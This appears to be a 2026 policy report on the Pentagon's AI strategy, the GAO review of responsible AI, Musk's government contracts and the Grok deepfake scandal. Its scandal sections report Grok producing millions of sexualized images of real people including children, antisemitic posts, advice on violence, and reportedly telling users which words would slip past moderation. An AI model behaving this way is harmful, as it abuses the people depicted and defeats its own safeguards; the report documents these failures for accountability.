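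The strategy departs most sharply from its predecessors in the paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", which promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The documents of 2020 to 2022 mostly treated responsibility as a matter of how the military itself defines a system's uses, tests it, monitors it and shuts it down. Hegseth's paragraph instead sets conditions on the products the Pentagon buys, barring models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. A model could meet both conditions and still fail every one of the 2020 principles, because neither condition covers safety testing, human judgment or the ability to turn a system off.

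The equitable principle is the most likely to conflict with the new language, since Hegseth paired his definition with an attack on diversity, equity and inclusion. The two do not have to conflict. An image-recognition system that misidentifies vehicles in one kind of terrain has an unintended bias, and correcting it makes the system more accurate. But an official who wants to avoid trouble may now hesitate to propose any work with "bias" in its title.

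### The legal standing of the principles and Directive 3000.09

Hegseth did not repeal or amend the 2020 principles. Mark Esper, then the defense secretary, had adopted them by memorandum, the same kind of document that Hegseth signed in January, so Hegseth could have withdrawn them by adding a sentence to his own. In October 2026, GAO still described the principles in the present tense and defined responsible AI as the approach that implements them. It also reported Hegseth's new requirements under the same term. The Pentagon therefore has two accounts of responsible AI, and no public document reconciles them.

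The tenets never had much legal force. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that they came in a memo and were "not a department instruction", though people building AI tools understood them to be important. A program manager who ignored a tenet before January risked little, and Hegseth had few binding requirements to abolish.

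He did order the CDAO to make sure all existing AI policy agreed with his memo, but set no deadline. This could substantially change the older guidance, one document at a time. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch planned to write new policies or adjust old ones, and was comparing specific uses of AI with current rules to find gaps and risks.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has firmer standing than the 2020 principles because it is a formal directive. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing, clear controls and proper training. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version requires AI in such weapons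 to conform to the 2020 principles, so the principles carry more weight there than in office software.

Defense One describes the older policy as a preference for "meaningful human control" and warns that commanders may now interpret or ignore it as they like. The directive itself uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels" of judgment, which can vary with the weapon and the situation, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. The "any lawful use" language does not cancel the directive, because that language limits what a supplier may forbid, while the directive binds the Pentagon's own staff.

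The January memo does not mention the directive, so the directive remained in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had amended it by December 2026. The order to bring AI policy into line might lead to a revision, but the directive belongs to the under secretary for policy, so the CDAO could not rewrite it alone. On a literal reading, the Barrier Removal Board could also waive parts of the directive, because it is an internal rule. The board could likewise waive parts of a 2024 manual on testing AI. Courtney notes that the manual requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data.

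### The October 2026 review

GAO began its audit in September 2024, more than a year before the memo, after a Senate committee asked it to examine how the Pentagon was carrying out its responsible AI guidance. The auditors interviewed CDAO officials, reviewed the department's documents and surveyed ten components: the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each component answered questions about one AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

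GAO said the ten projects it reviewed cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The survey answers also predate the report. The components gave them between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), although GAO updated its project descriptions to March 2026.

Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. But four respondents told GAO that no requirements for their project matched the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

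Six respondents said that their teams had identified operational risks, a figure NPR emphasizes. The guidelines ask teams to look for risks, so the four teams that had identified none may be the greater worry. Two written answers bear directly on the January strategy, because Hegseth wants many more commercial models and wants them on classified networks. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

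CDAO records showed 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort unfinished in April 2026. The Responsible AI Division, the CDAO team that supports this work, had three of its ten authorized posts filled in February, and CDAO officials thought it unlikely that the division would fill the others while the office was restructuring. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to solve common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said they had difficulties in those months that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own oversight structure and struggled to learn what others had done. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI.

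GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October and did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

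Most of these failures predate the memo. The council's break began under the Biden administration and ended five months before Hegseth signed. The survey answers also come from before January 2026. The pathway was more than three and a half years old by then, so most of the delay on the 29 unfinished tasks had already built up. GAO's figure does not show, however, how many tasks the CDAO completed between January and April. A 2023 staffing memo had authorized the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. The restructuring that now keeps seven of them empty followed from the office's move under Emil Michael in August 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had reported the Pentagon's wider trouble identifying its AI workforce more than two years before Hegseth's memo.

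The present leadership does bear some responsibility. Hegseth's hiring orders were meant to bring in AI specialists quickly, but a month later CDAO officials expected the responsible AI posts to stay empty. The council still had no charter in October 2026, though writing one takes very little work.

### Discarded or replaced?

Defense One declared in its headline that "ethics are out" and counted responsible AI among the obstacles Hegseth wanted removed. The memo partly supports this, since Hegseth dropped the principles from the strategy, mocked the thinking behind them and listed testing among the blockers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. If he is right, neglecting responsible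 AI would also make weapons less effective.

The argument for the strategy begins with Michael's view, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Plenty of examples support him. The responsible AI program left almost half of its tasks unfinished after nearly four years, and its main council stopped meeting for months. Courtney adds that security approvals in all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer, and that one service's testers need not accept another's evidence. If the Air Force had certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would have to evaluate it from scratch before using it on ships' turbines.

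But these examples concern two different processes. The delays Courtney describes come from security authorization and separate testing regimes. GAO found that the responsible AI program had too few staff to help the components that wanted its advice, so it is unlikely to have delayed many weapons. Hegseth had good reason to address the authorization and testing delays, and his order that commands accept one another's security approvals does so directly. Courtney thinks he should have gone further, because the Barrier Removal Board handles obstacles one at a time and does not create a permanent process for every service to accept a certified model.

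The old program had also produced more than its critics allow. It completed 35 of its 64 tasks. According to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, the division wrote the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and leads its red teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The division also built a Responsible AI Toolkit. The biography, which is likely to present the division's work favorably, calls the toolkit a focal point of the "Secure-by-Design" part of America's AI Action Plan, the White House plan with which Hegseth said his strategy was aligned.

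Hegseth can therefore reasonably be said to have replaced slow approvals, but not responsible AI. He left the old responsible AI program in place, changed the meaning of its name, and ordered no new system for checking whether AI is safe enough to use. Congress had already ordered something closer to a successor in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team whose standards must cover performance, testing and security as well as ethics.

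## 12 January 2026: the launch at Starbase and Elon Musk's business with the government

Three days after signing the strategy, Hegseth presented it publicly at Starbase, the small Texas city that SpaceX built around its rocket factory. He and other senior Pentagon officials had toured the factory first, and the audience included SpaceX staff and members of Congress. The visit was part of his "Arsenal of Freedom" tour of the defense industry.

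The Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, begins with a short welcome from Musk. He said that manufacturing at scale was critical to America's strength and that SpaceX wanted to "make Star Trek real". He did not mention Grok, xAI or artificial intelligence.

Hegseth thanked Google for bringing Gemini to the department, then announced that "the next frontier AI model company to join GenAI.mil" would be "Grok from xAI, which will go live later this month". He also promised that "very soon, we will have the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and ...".

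The Pentagon missed the 31 January deadline for its promise about Grok by seven months. Hegseth gave no date for the broader promise beyond "very soon". He named no companies in it, so he did not commit the Pentagon to putting Grok itself on classified networks.

The Pentagon had already announced the Grok deal on 22 December 2025, with access to begin as soon as early 2026, according to *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations* (Chu, 2025). At Starbase, Hegseth announced the deal again beside Musk, the company's owner, and narrowed the start date to January.

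Hegseth also held up SpaceX as a model for the Pentagon, crediting Musk with a method he summarized as "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market flotation, describes the same method in five steps. The last step, which Hegseth left out, is to automate only processes already proven to work.

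Cameron Stanley then became head of the CDAO, and Owen West was to take over the Defense Innovation Unit in March. West had led the Pentagon's part of DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Musk ran for President Trump in early 2025.

### What Musk sold to the government

Musk controlled two Pentagon suppliers on the day of the speech, and SpaceX was by far the larger. US agencies provided a fifth of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion of about $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That revenue includes the sales of xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX bought later, so the government's share of the rocket and satellite business alone was probably higher. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International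 Space Station.

On 9 January, the day Hegseth signed the memo, the Space Force announced another $739 million for SpaceX. The money covers nine launches over three years for the Space Development Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Sweeps Another Round of Space Force’s More Commercial-Like Launch Orders* reported that five of the nine will carry satellites that detect and track missiles. The previous October, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, assigned SpaceX five other missions for $714 million.

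xAI's business with the government was tiny by comparison. Its Pentagon contract of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. The company also put its products on the General Services Administration's price list, so that any federal agency could buy them, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok is now working with the federal government*.

In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement offering Grok across the government for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, and Google, Anthropic and Meta had also made government deals. None of the companies was earning much at these prices. They were presumably hoping that officials would get used to their products and pay more later.

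Hegseth's speech also named SpaceX, along with Google, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle and Microsoft, as a partner that would help expand the Pentagon's computing power, which could mean another line of business for Musk. SpaceX was then known for rockets and satellites, and xAI owned the large AI data centers in Musk's group, in and around Memphis.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, three weeks after the speech. xAI had acquired X in March 2025, so SpaceX now owned Grok, X and the data centers. Musk controlled both companies in each deal.

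The merger helped xAI more obviously than it helped SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. So even part of a $200 million contract and a defense secretary's public approval mattered to xAI in January.

In its June prospectus, SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, which would raise roughly $75 billion. Musk would keep about 82 percent of the votes.

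SpaceX's government work kept growing after the merger. In May 2026 it won two awards connected with Starshield, its satellite business for government customers: $2.29 billion for communications and $4.16 billion for tracking aircraft and other objects in the air, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts*. Each award is more than ten times the ceiling of the AI contract.

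The Starshield name has since spread to Grok. On 31 August the Department of War launched the military chatbot as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", in a press release that does not explain the name or mention xAI, SpaceX or Musk. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) dates the Pentagon's contract with "Starshield AI" to more than a year earlier, but the CDAO had announced that contract under xAI's name. As late as June, SpaceX's prospectus defined Starshield as a satellite network and called the government version of Grok "xAI Gov". SpaceX most likely moved its government AI work under a brand that military buyers already knew from satellites. It may also have wanted to distance the product from the Grok that the public knew, though neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon has given that as a reason.

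The merger means that dropping Grok would bring the Pentagon into conflict with the company that launches most of its satellites.

### The break with Trump and the return

Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking the One Big Beautiful Bill. Trump threatened to cut all government contracts with Musk's companies (Fortune, 2025). Musk replied that he might retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, NASA's main way of getting astronauts to the space station and back. He withdrew the threat within hours, and the contracts continued. Neither man could easily have carried out his threat, because NASA needed the capsule and SpaceX needed the government's money.

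Trump and Musk shook hands in September at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described the January event as "fresh evidence" that Musk was back in favor, and noted that Hegseth went ahead with Grok despite a worldwide outcry over its sexualized images of real people. Sheehan Zaino (2026) wrote in *Arsenal of Freedom or Indebtedness* that it was Musk's first appearance on stage with a senior member of the administration since his break with Trump. In his speech, Hegseth counted Musk among the business people "already in government", although Musk had left seven months earlier.

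### The charge of favoritism

Critics of the Starbase event had two separate complaints, one about the place and one about the supplier, and different rules apply to each.

No rule stops a defense secretary from speaking at a contractor's plant, and secretaries of both parties have often done so. The Pentagon had mentioned both Lockheed Martin and SpaceX in its advance notice as companies held back by bureaucracy. Federal standards of conduct forbid officials to use their position to endorse a company or its products. Hegseth could properly explain what the department was buying, but he came closer to an endorsement when he told the Pentagon, on the supplier's premises, to copy the supplier's methods. The main conflict-of-interest law, which bars federal employees from decisions that affect their own finances, had covered Musk at DOGE. It did not apply to him in January because he was by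 then a private businessman.

A federal contract normally requires full and open competition, and a losing bidder can protest to GAO. The July 2025 AI awards were instead prototype agreements, for which the law requires competition only as far as practicable and gives rivals much weaker grounds for protest. The CDAO announced the four winners but did not publish how it had compared them with other companies.

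Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in September 2025 to ask how xAI had won its contract, citing a report that the company had been a late addition to the group. She also asked whether Musk had gained an unfair advantage from the government data he could access through DOGE. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, had already led a coalition that asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, though it objected mainly to the model's biased and false answers.

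The strongest evidence of favoritism in the AI contract is the report that xAI was added late. Someone may have made room for Musk's company, but there is also an ordinary explanation. xAI was younger than its rivals and had only recently produced a model that could compete with theirs, so a buyer who began looking in 2024 might reasonably have left it off the first list. The timing makes a favor from President Trump himself less likely, because he and Musk were still feuding when the contract was awarded in July 2025, and Trump had threatened to end Musk's contracts only the month before. xAI could still have benefited from contacts that Musk or his DOGE staff had made earlier in the year.

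Defenders of the Pentagon's choice of Grok can point out that three rivals received equal contracts and that Gemini arrived on GenAI.mil first. These facts show that the Pentagon had not handed military AI to Musk alone. They are weaker evidence that Grok deserved to be selected, because the Pentagon could have chosen one of the four companies for reasons other than merit.

Grok does not appear to have received special treatment afterwards. The Pentagon publicized Grok in December and January and announced ChatGPT only in February, but Vincent reported that both models opened to users on the same day in August. If Musk's friends in the Pentagon were trying to speed up Grok's release, they did not get it to users before ChatGPT.

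The timing of the $739 million launch award also "raised eyebrows", according to International Business Times UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), which put SpaceX's federal contracts since 2008 at more than $22 billion. The Space Force's award process makes a personal favor unlikely. According to Erwin's *Space Force awards $739 million in launch orders to SpaceX* (2026), the Space Force selects a group of eligible companies in advance, and they then compete for each mission. GovConWire later counted seven eligible companies, several of which were still developing their rockets in January.

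SpaceX also tends to be cheap. In the October round, which covered harder missions, its five launches cost an average of $143 million, compared with $214 million for its rival United Launch Alliance's two. The comparison is rough because the missions differ, but the Space Force had ordinary reasons to choose SpaceX. Hegseth reminded his audience that the company once had to sue the department to be allowed to compete.

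There is no public evidence that Hegseth or Trump steered either contract to Musk, but there is plenty that Hegseth publicly showed a preference for Musk's companies. Procurement officials who later had to choose between a Musk company and a competitor knew which one their secretary had thanked and told them to imitate. He could influence them this way without breaking a procurement rule, and the effect would be hard to trace to a particular contract.

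On 30 September 2026, Musk appeared at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, with Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. All three were joining a Pentagon study of future war, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). The study, Project Meridian, deals with automated and AI-powered weapons, and SpaceX and Anduril could both profit from its recommendations, according to *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026).

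People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg Government that SpaceX and xAI had already entered a Pentagon contest in February to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones (*SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech*, 2026). An adviser on such a study can influence what the military decides it needs before companies compete for a contract. That is a more direct conflict of interest than hosting a speech. Whether the law that covered Musk at DOGE applies to him again depends on the terms of his appointment.

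## January 2026: Grok is admitted during its sexual deepfake scandal

Hegseth said on 12 January that Grok would join GenAI.mil. Indonesia and Malaysia had just blocked the chatbot, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation the same day. For two weeks, people on X had been using Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, creating realistic fake pictures known as deepfakes. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to questions about Grok's problems, as Toropin and Klepper (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*.

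| Date | The scandal | Grok and the government |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | | The Pentagon announces its agreement with xAI |
| 29 December | X offers users a tool that alters real photos | |
| 9 January 2026 | X restricts the tool to paying users | Hegseth signs the January memo |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | Hegseth says Grok will go live that month |
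| 14 January | X announces further limits; California opens an investigation | |
| 22 January | Researchers publish estimates of the number of images | |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general write to xAI | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 31 January | | The month ends without Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 2 February | | Thirty groups ask the White House budget office to suspend federal use of Grok |
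| 3 February | French authorities search X's Paris offices | |
| 9 February | | Six senators write to Hegseth |
| 23 February | | Axios reports a deal to use Grok in classified systems |

The Pentagon signed its agreement a week before X released the editing tool, so it could not have considered the January images then, but they were international news by the day of the speech.

### What Grok did with photographs

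The new feature let X users remove the clothes from people in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, according to The Independent. A user could tag the @grok account in a reply to a stranger's post and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Software that undresses people in photos had existed for years, but X built it into the site where people had already posted the photos and where the victim's acquaintances might see the result. Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, also had a "spicy" mode that turned AI-generated pictures into sexualized clips.

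The most widely quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, or 65 percent, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 sexualized images of children, according to The New York Times (2026). Those shares imply about 3 million sexualized images among the full 4.6 million, including about 23,000 sexualized images of children.

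The sample is large enough to make the first estimate precise if the images were classified correctly. The estimate for children depends on 101 cases, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some of the 3 million may therefore be pictures that adults requested of themselves.

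The New York Times separately analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated from these results that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, which is broadly consistent with CCDH's figure of 270,000 a day for men, women and children together.

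### The harm to children

Nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children that CCDH found were still public on X a week or more later (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March. According to their complaint, abusers took one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos, made sexual material from them and spread it online (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The teenagers allege that the perpetrator used another company's app, which had licensed xAI's technology (Quartz, 2026), so limits on the @grok account would not have prevented this.

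A survivor of child abuse has also sued xAI, alleging that Grok used existing abuse material to produce new images of her. The law she is suing under allows victims at least $150,000 for each violation, according to Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*.

X and xAI together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearinghouse in December 2025 and 220,234 in January. Oregon, which later sued, treats the increase as evidence that Grok's safeguards were poor. It could be, but a company also files more reports when it searches harder for such material, and the figures cover all of X. Oregon also makes a more damaging claim, that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 initially gave investigators enough information to act on.

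### What xAI changed

The 9 January restriction made people pay for image generation on X but did not stop the abuse. On 14 January X announced that the @grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked users from generating such pictures "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). Musk wrote the same day that Grok, with adult content switched on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones.

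Even the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January accepted that these measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. But the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in images after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In February, Reuters reporters still obtained sexualized pictures after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. Virginia's investigators later found the moderation inconsistent and said that Grok would advise users which words to avoid.

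### Bans, investigations and lawsuits

The bans were short. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, while the Philippines blocked Grok for less than a week. The investigations have lasted longer. Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February, and Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. In *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen wrote that Washington "largely stands aside", in contrast to France, whose authorities searched X's offices.

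Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law, arguing that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. By then, more than a dozen individuals had sued SpaceX, which had owned xAI since February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

Virginia and Oregon both accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with such weak protections was itself an unlawful trade practice. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. The total depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Neither case had been decided by early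 December.

SpaceX replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it had promptly tightened those safeguards, and that programs called classifiers screen every prompt and image for forbidden content. In Britain, where member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of herself, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. It has also sued at least two Americans whom it accuses of using Grok to make abuse material. In July, xAI said it had removed 52,222 accounts that year and that its work had contributed to at least 244 arrests.

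### Earlier failures and the letters to Washington

Members of Congress and advocacy groups had objected to the government's use of Grok for months before the scandal. After the antisemitic "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025, a group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of relying on a "compromised product subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Grok had also expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews.

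Public Citizen's coalition wrote to the White House budget office in August 2025, four months before X released the new tool. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* includes "Creating nonconsensual sexual images" in the coalition's list of Grok's failures, so the kind of abuse that spread in January was already a known risk. The coalition wrote again in October, after the General Services Administration (GSA) had made Grok available to every agency.

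In the third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), thirty groups asked the budget office to suspend Grok under GSA's contract, investigate how agencies adopted it, publish all safety tests, and explain the legal basis for keeping it. They relied on the budget office's own rule that agencies must stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. But the letter never mentions the Pentagon. The Pentagon had its own agreement with xAI, so suspending GSA's contract alone would not have kept Grok off GenAI.mil.

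The coalition's press release, Public Citizen's *New Letter Warns Next Grok ‘Mistake’ Could Be Leaked National Security Files*, did discuss the Pentagon, but it said that Grok "now" had access to classified documents. Hegseth had not announced that.

Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February. In the letter, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), they asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's antisemitic and sexual output before the Starbase speech, whether it had compared Grok with other models, and how it would prevent similar output. They also asked whether X, SpaceX or anyone else outside the department would see what military staff typed into Grok. They gave Hegseth until 2 March to answer.

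Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned the xAI contract the previous September, sent ten more questions on 15 March, after the reports of a classified deal. Warren (2026) also pointed out that Grok had earlier given users advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks, and that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google's search results. She requested, by 30 March, a copy of the agreement, the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI, and details of any testing.

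There is no public record of a substantive answer from the Pentagon or the budget office to any of these letters, though either may have replied privately. Other Democrats wrote to Musk, including members of the House Science Committee on 16 January and three senior members of the Energy and Commerce Committee in February. When the Pentagon launched Grok in August, it described the product as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" and did not mention the scandal.

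### From a public image tool to a military chatbot

Critics tended to treat Grok as the same system wherever it ran. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own* cited Grok's antisemitic and conspiratorial claims and asked what would happen when "that same model" summarized briefings or drafted memos for a federal agency. The military product shares some parts with the public one, but probably not the part that caused the scandal.

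In its launch announcement, the Department of War listed reasoning modes, workspaces, saved projects and reusable "playbooks" for routine work. It did not list image generation. This omission does not prove that the Pentagon has disabled image tools, but nothing suggests that personnel can use GenAI.mil to create and post sexual deepfakes.

The military and public versions of Grok probably use text models with the same or closely related weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Pentagon said in December that the military version would be "based on the Grok family of models", in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. GSA's agreement covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, according to ExecutiveGov, and xAI also offered both to the public. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI has said which version runs on GenAI.mil or whether xAI trained it further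 for military use.

Chatbots usually pass requests for pictures to a separate image model, so the deepfakes are fairly weak evidence about how Grok writes a memo. The antisemitic posts are better evidence because they were text. But they followed an update, and a company can change a chatbot's standing instructions without changing its weights, so the Pentagon could insist on different instructions.

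Most of xAI's fixes don't apply to GenAI.mil either. The payment rule, the block on edits by the @grok account, the limits by country and the classifiers that screen images all belong to the public service. GenAI.mil needs its own text filters. IL5 approval does not guarantee them, and the Pentagon has not described them.

GSA tested Grok before offering it to agencies, and its AI safety team found that Grok 4 met the agency's guidelines, according to FedScoop. But GSA officials warned that Grok was too compliant and easy to manipulate, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Public Citizen. Musk had called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" after the July posts. The military version could have the same problem. A model that produces sexualized pictures on request may also produce false summaries that suit the user, though only tests of the military version could show whether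 it does.

xAI's testing and monitoring practices are the part of the scandal most directly relevant to the Pentagon. Oregon alleges that the company released Grok without adequate red-teaming, independent evaluation or monitoring of how people evaded its rules. If that is right, the Pentagon has a reason to check every update closely, but Hegseth wants it to be able to deploy new models within 30 days.

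Virginia's explanation of the scandal is more reassuring for the Pentagon than SpaceX's. The state says that Musk's companies deliberately left out standard safeguards to attract users. A company that did so could presumably build a stricter product for a customer that asked for one. SpaceX says that it had safeguards and that determined people got around them. That defense may help it in court, but it should worry a military customer, because foreign intelligence services will try harder to get around safeguards than people on X did.

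## Live posts from X inside a military chatbot

The Pentagon wanted Grok partly for its access to X, the social network where the January deepfakes spread. The Department of War announced its agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025 and promised that GenAI.mil users would get "real-time global insights from the X platform", which would give them "a decisive information advantage". As of early December 2026, no public source had said whether the military version of Grok had this feature.

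### What the Pentagon promised

The announcement devotes one sentence to the promised insights from X. "Insights" could mean the posts themselves, summaries written by Grok, or figures on what people are discussing. The Pentagon set no separate date for the material from X and did not say whether staff would see anything that an ordinary X user could not find.

xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), published the same day, went a little further and promised military users "unique access" to these insights. The company did not explain what was unique. It may have meant only that Grok has a direct connection to X's search system. xAI described its models for classified work separately, and there it offered "real-time insights" without mentioning X. The explicit promise about X therefore covers GenAI.mil at IL5 and not the secret networks.

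The offer was new in December. When xAI (2025) launched its government products in July, it listed a research tool called Deep Search but did not mention posts from X.

### How Grok finds and uses posts

Grok can look up posts on X before it answers, much as Gemini for Government looks up web pages. *X Search*, xAI's developer guide, explains how. The military version may differ, but the basic steps would probably be the same. Suppose a logistics officer asks whether a foreign port is still open after reports of an explosion.

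1. **Search.** Grok receives the question along with a list of search functions, and writes its own queries. It can look for exact words, for posts with a similar meaning, or for users by name or description.
2. **Selection.** X's search system returns a set of posts. For a keyword search, these are either the "Top" posts or the latest ones. Grok can then open a promising post together with the posts it answers and the replies below it, or search again.
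3. **Insertion.** The software adds the posts to the prompt, next to the officer's question. Grok leaves out pictures and videos unless the developer has turned on the settings for viewing them.
4. **Answer.** Grok writes a reply based on the posts and on what it learned in training, and cites the posts it used.

In xAI's sample outputs, Grok fetched only 19 posts for one request and 44 for another. An answer about the port might therefore depend on a few dozen posts that X's search system chose from many thousands.

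A developer can narrow the search by date and limit it to up to 20 named accounts or exclude up to 20. The officer's unit could, for example, restrict Grok to posts from the port authority, the coast guard and a few shipping companies.

### What changes on a closed network

GenAI.mil's unclassified network connects to the internet, so Grok could search X directly, but the search terms would go to X. A query that combines a port's name with a date could reveal something about a planned operation, even if neither detail is secret.

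The secret and top-secret networks have no such route, so the Pentagon would have to bring copies of posts in. A program on the internet side would collect posts on chosen subjects, and a filter would check them for malicious code. They would then pass through a data diode, a device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. A program on the classified side would store and index the posts so the model could search them.

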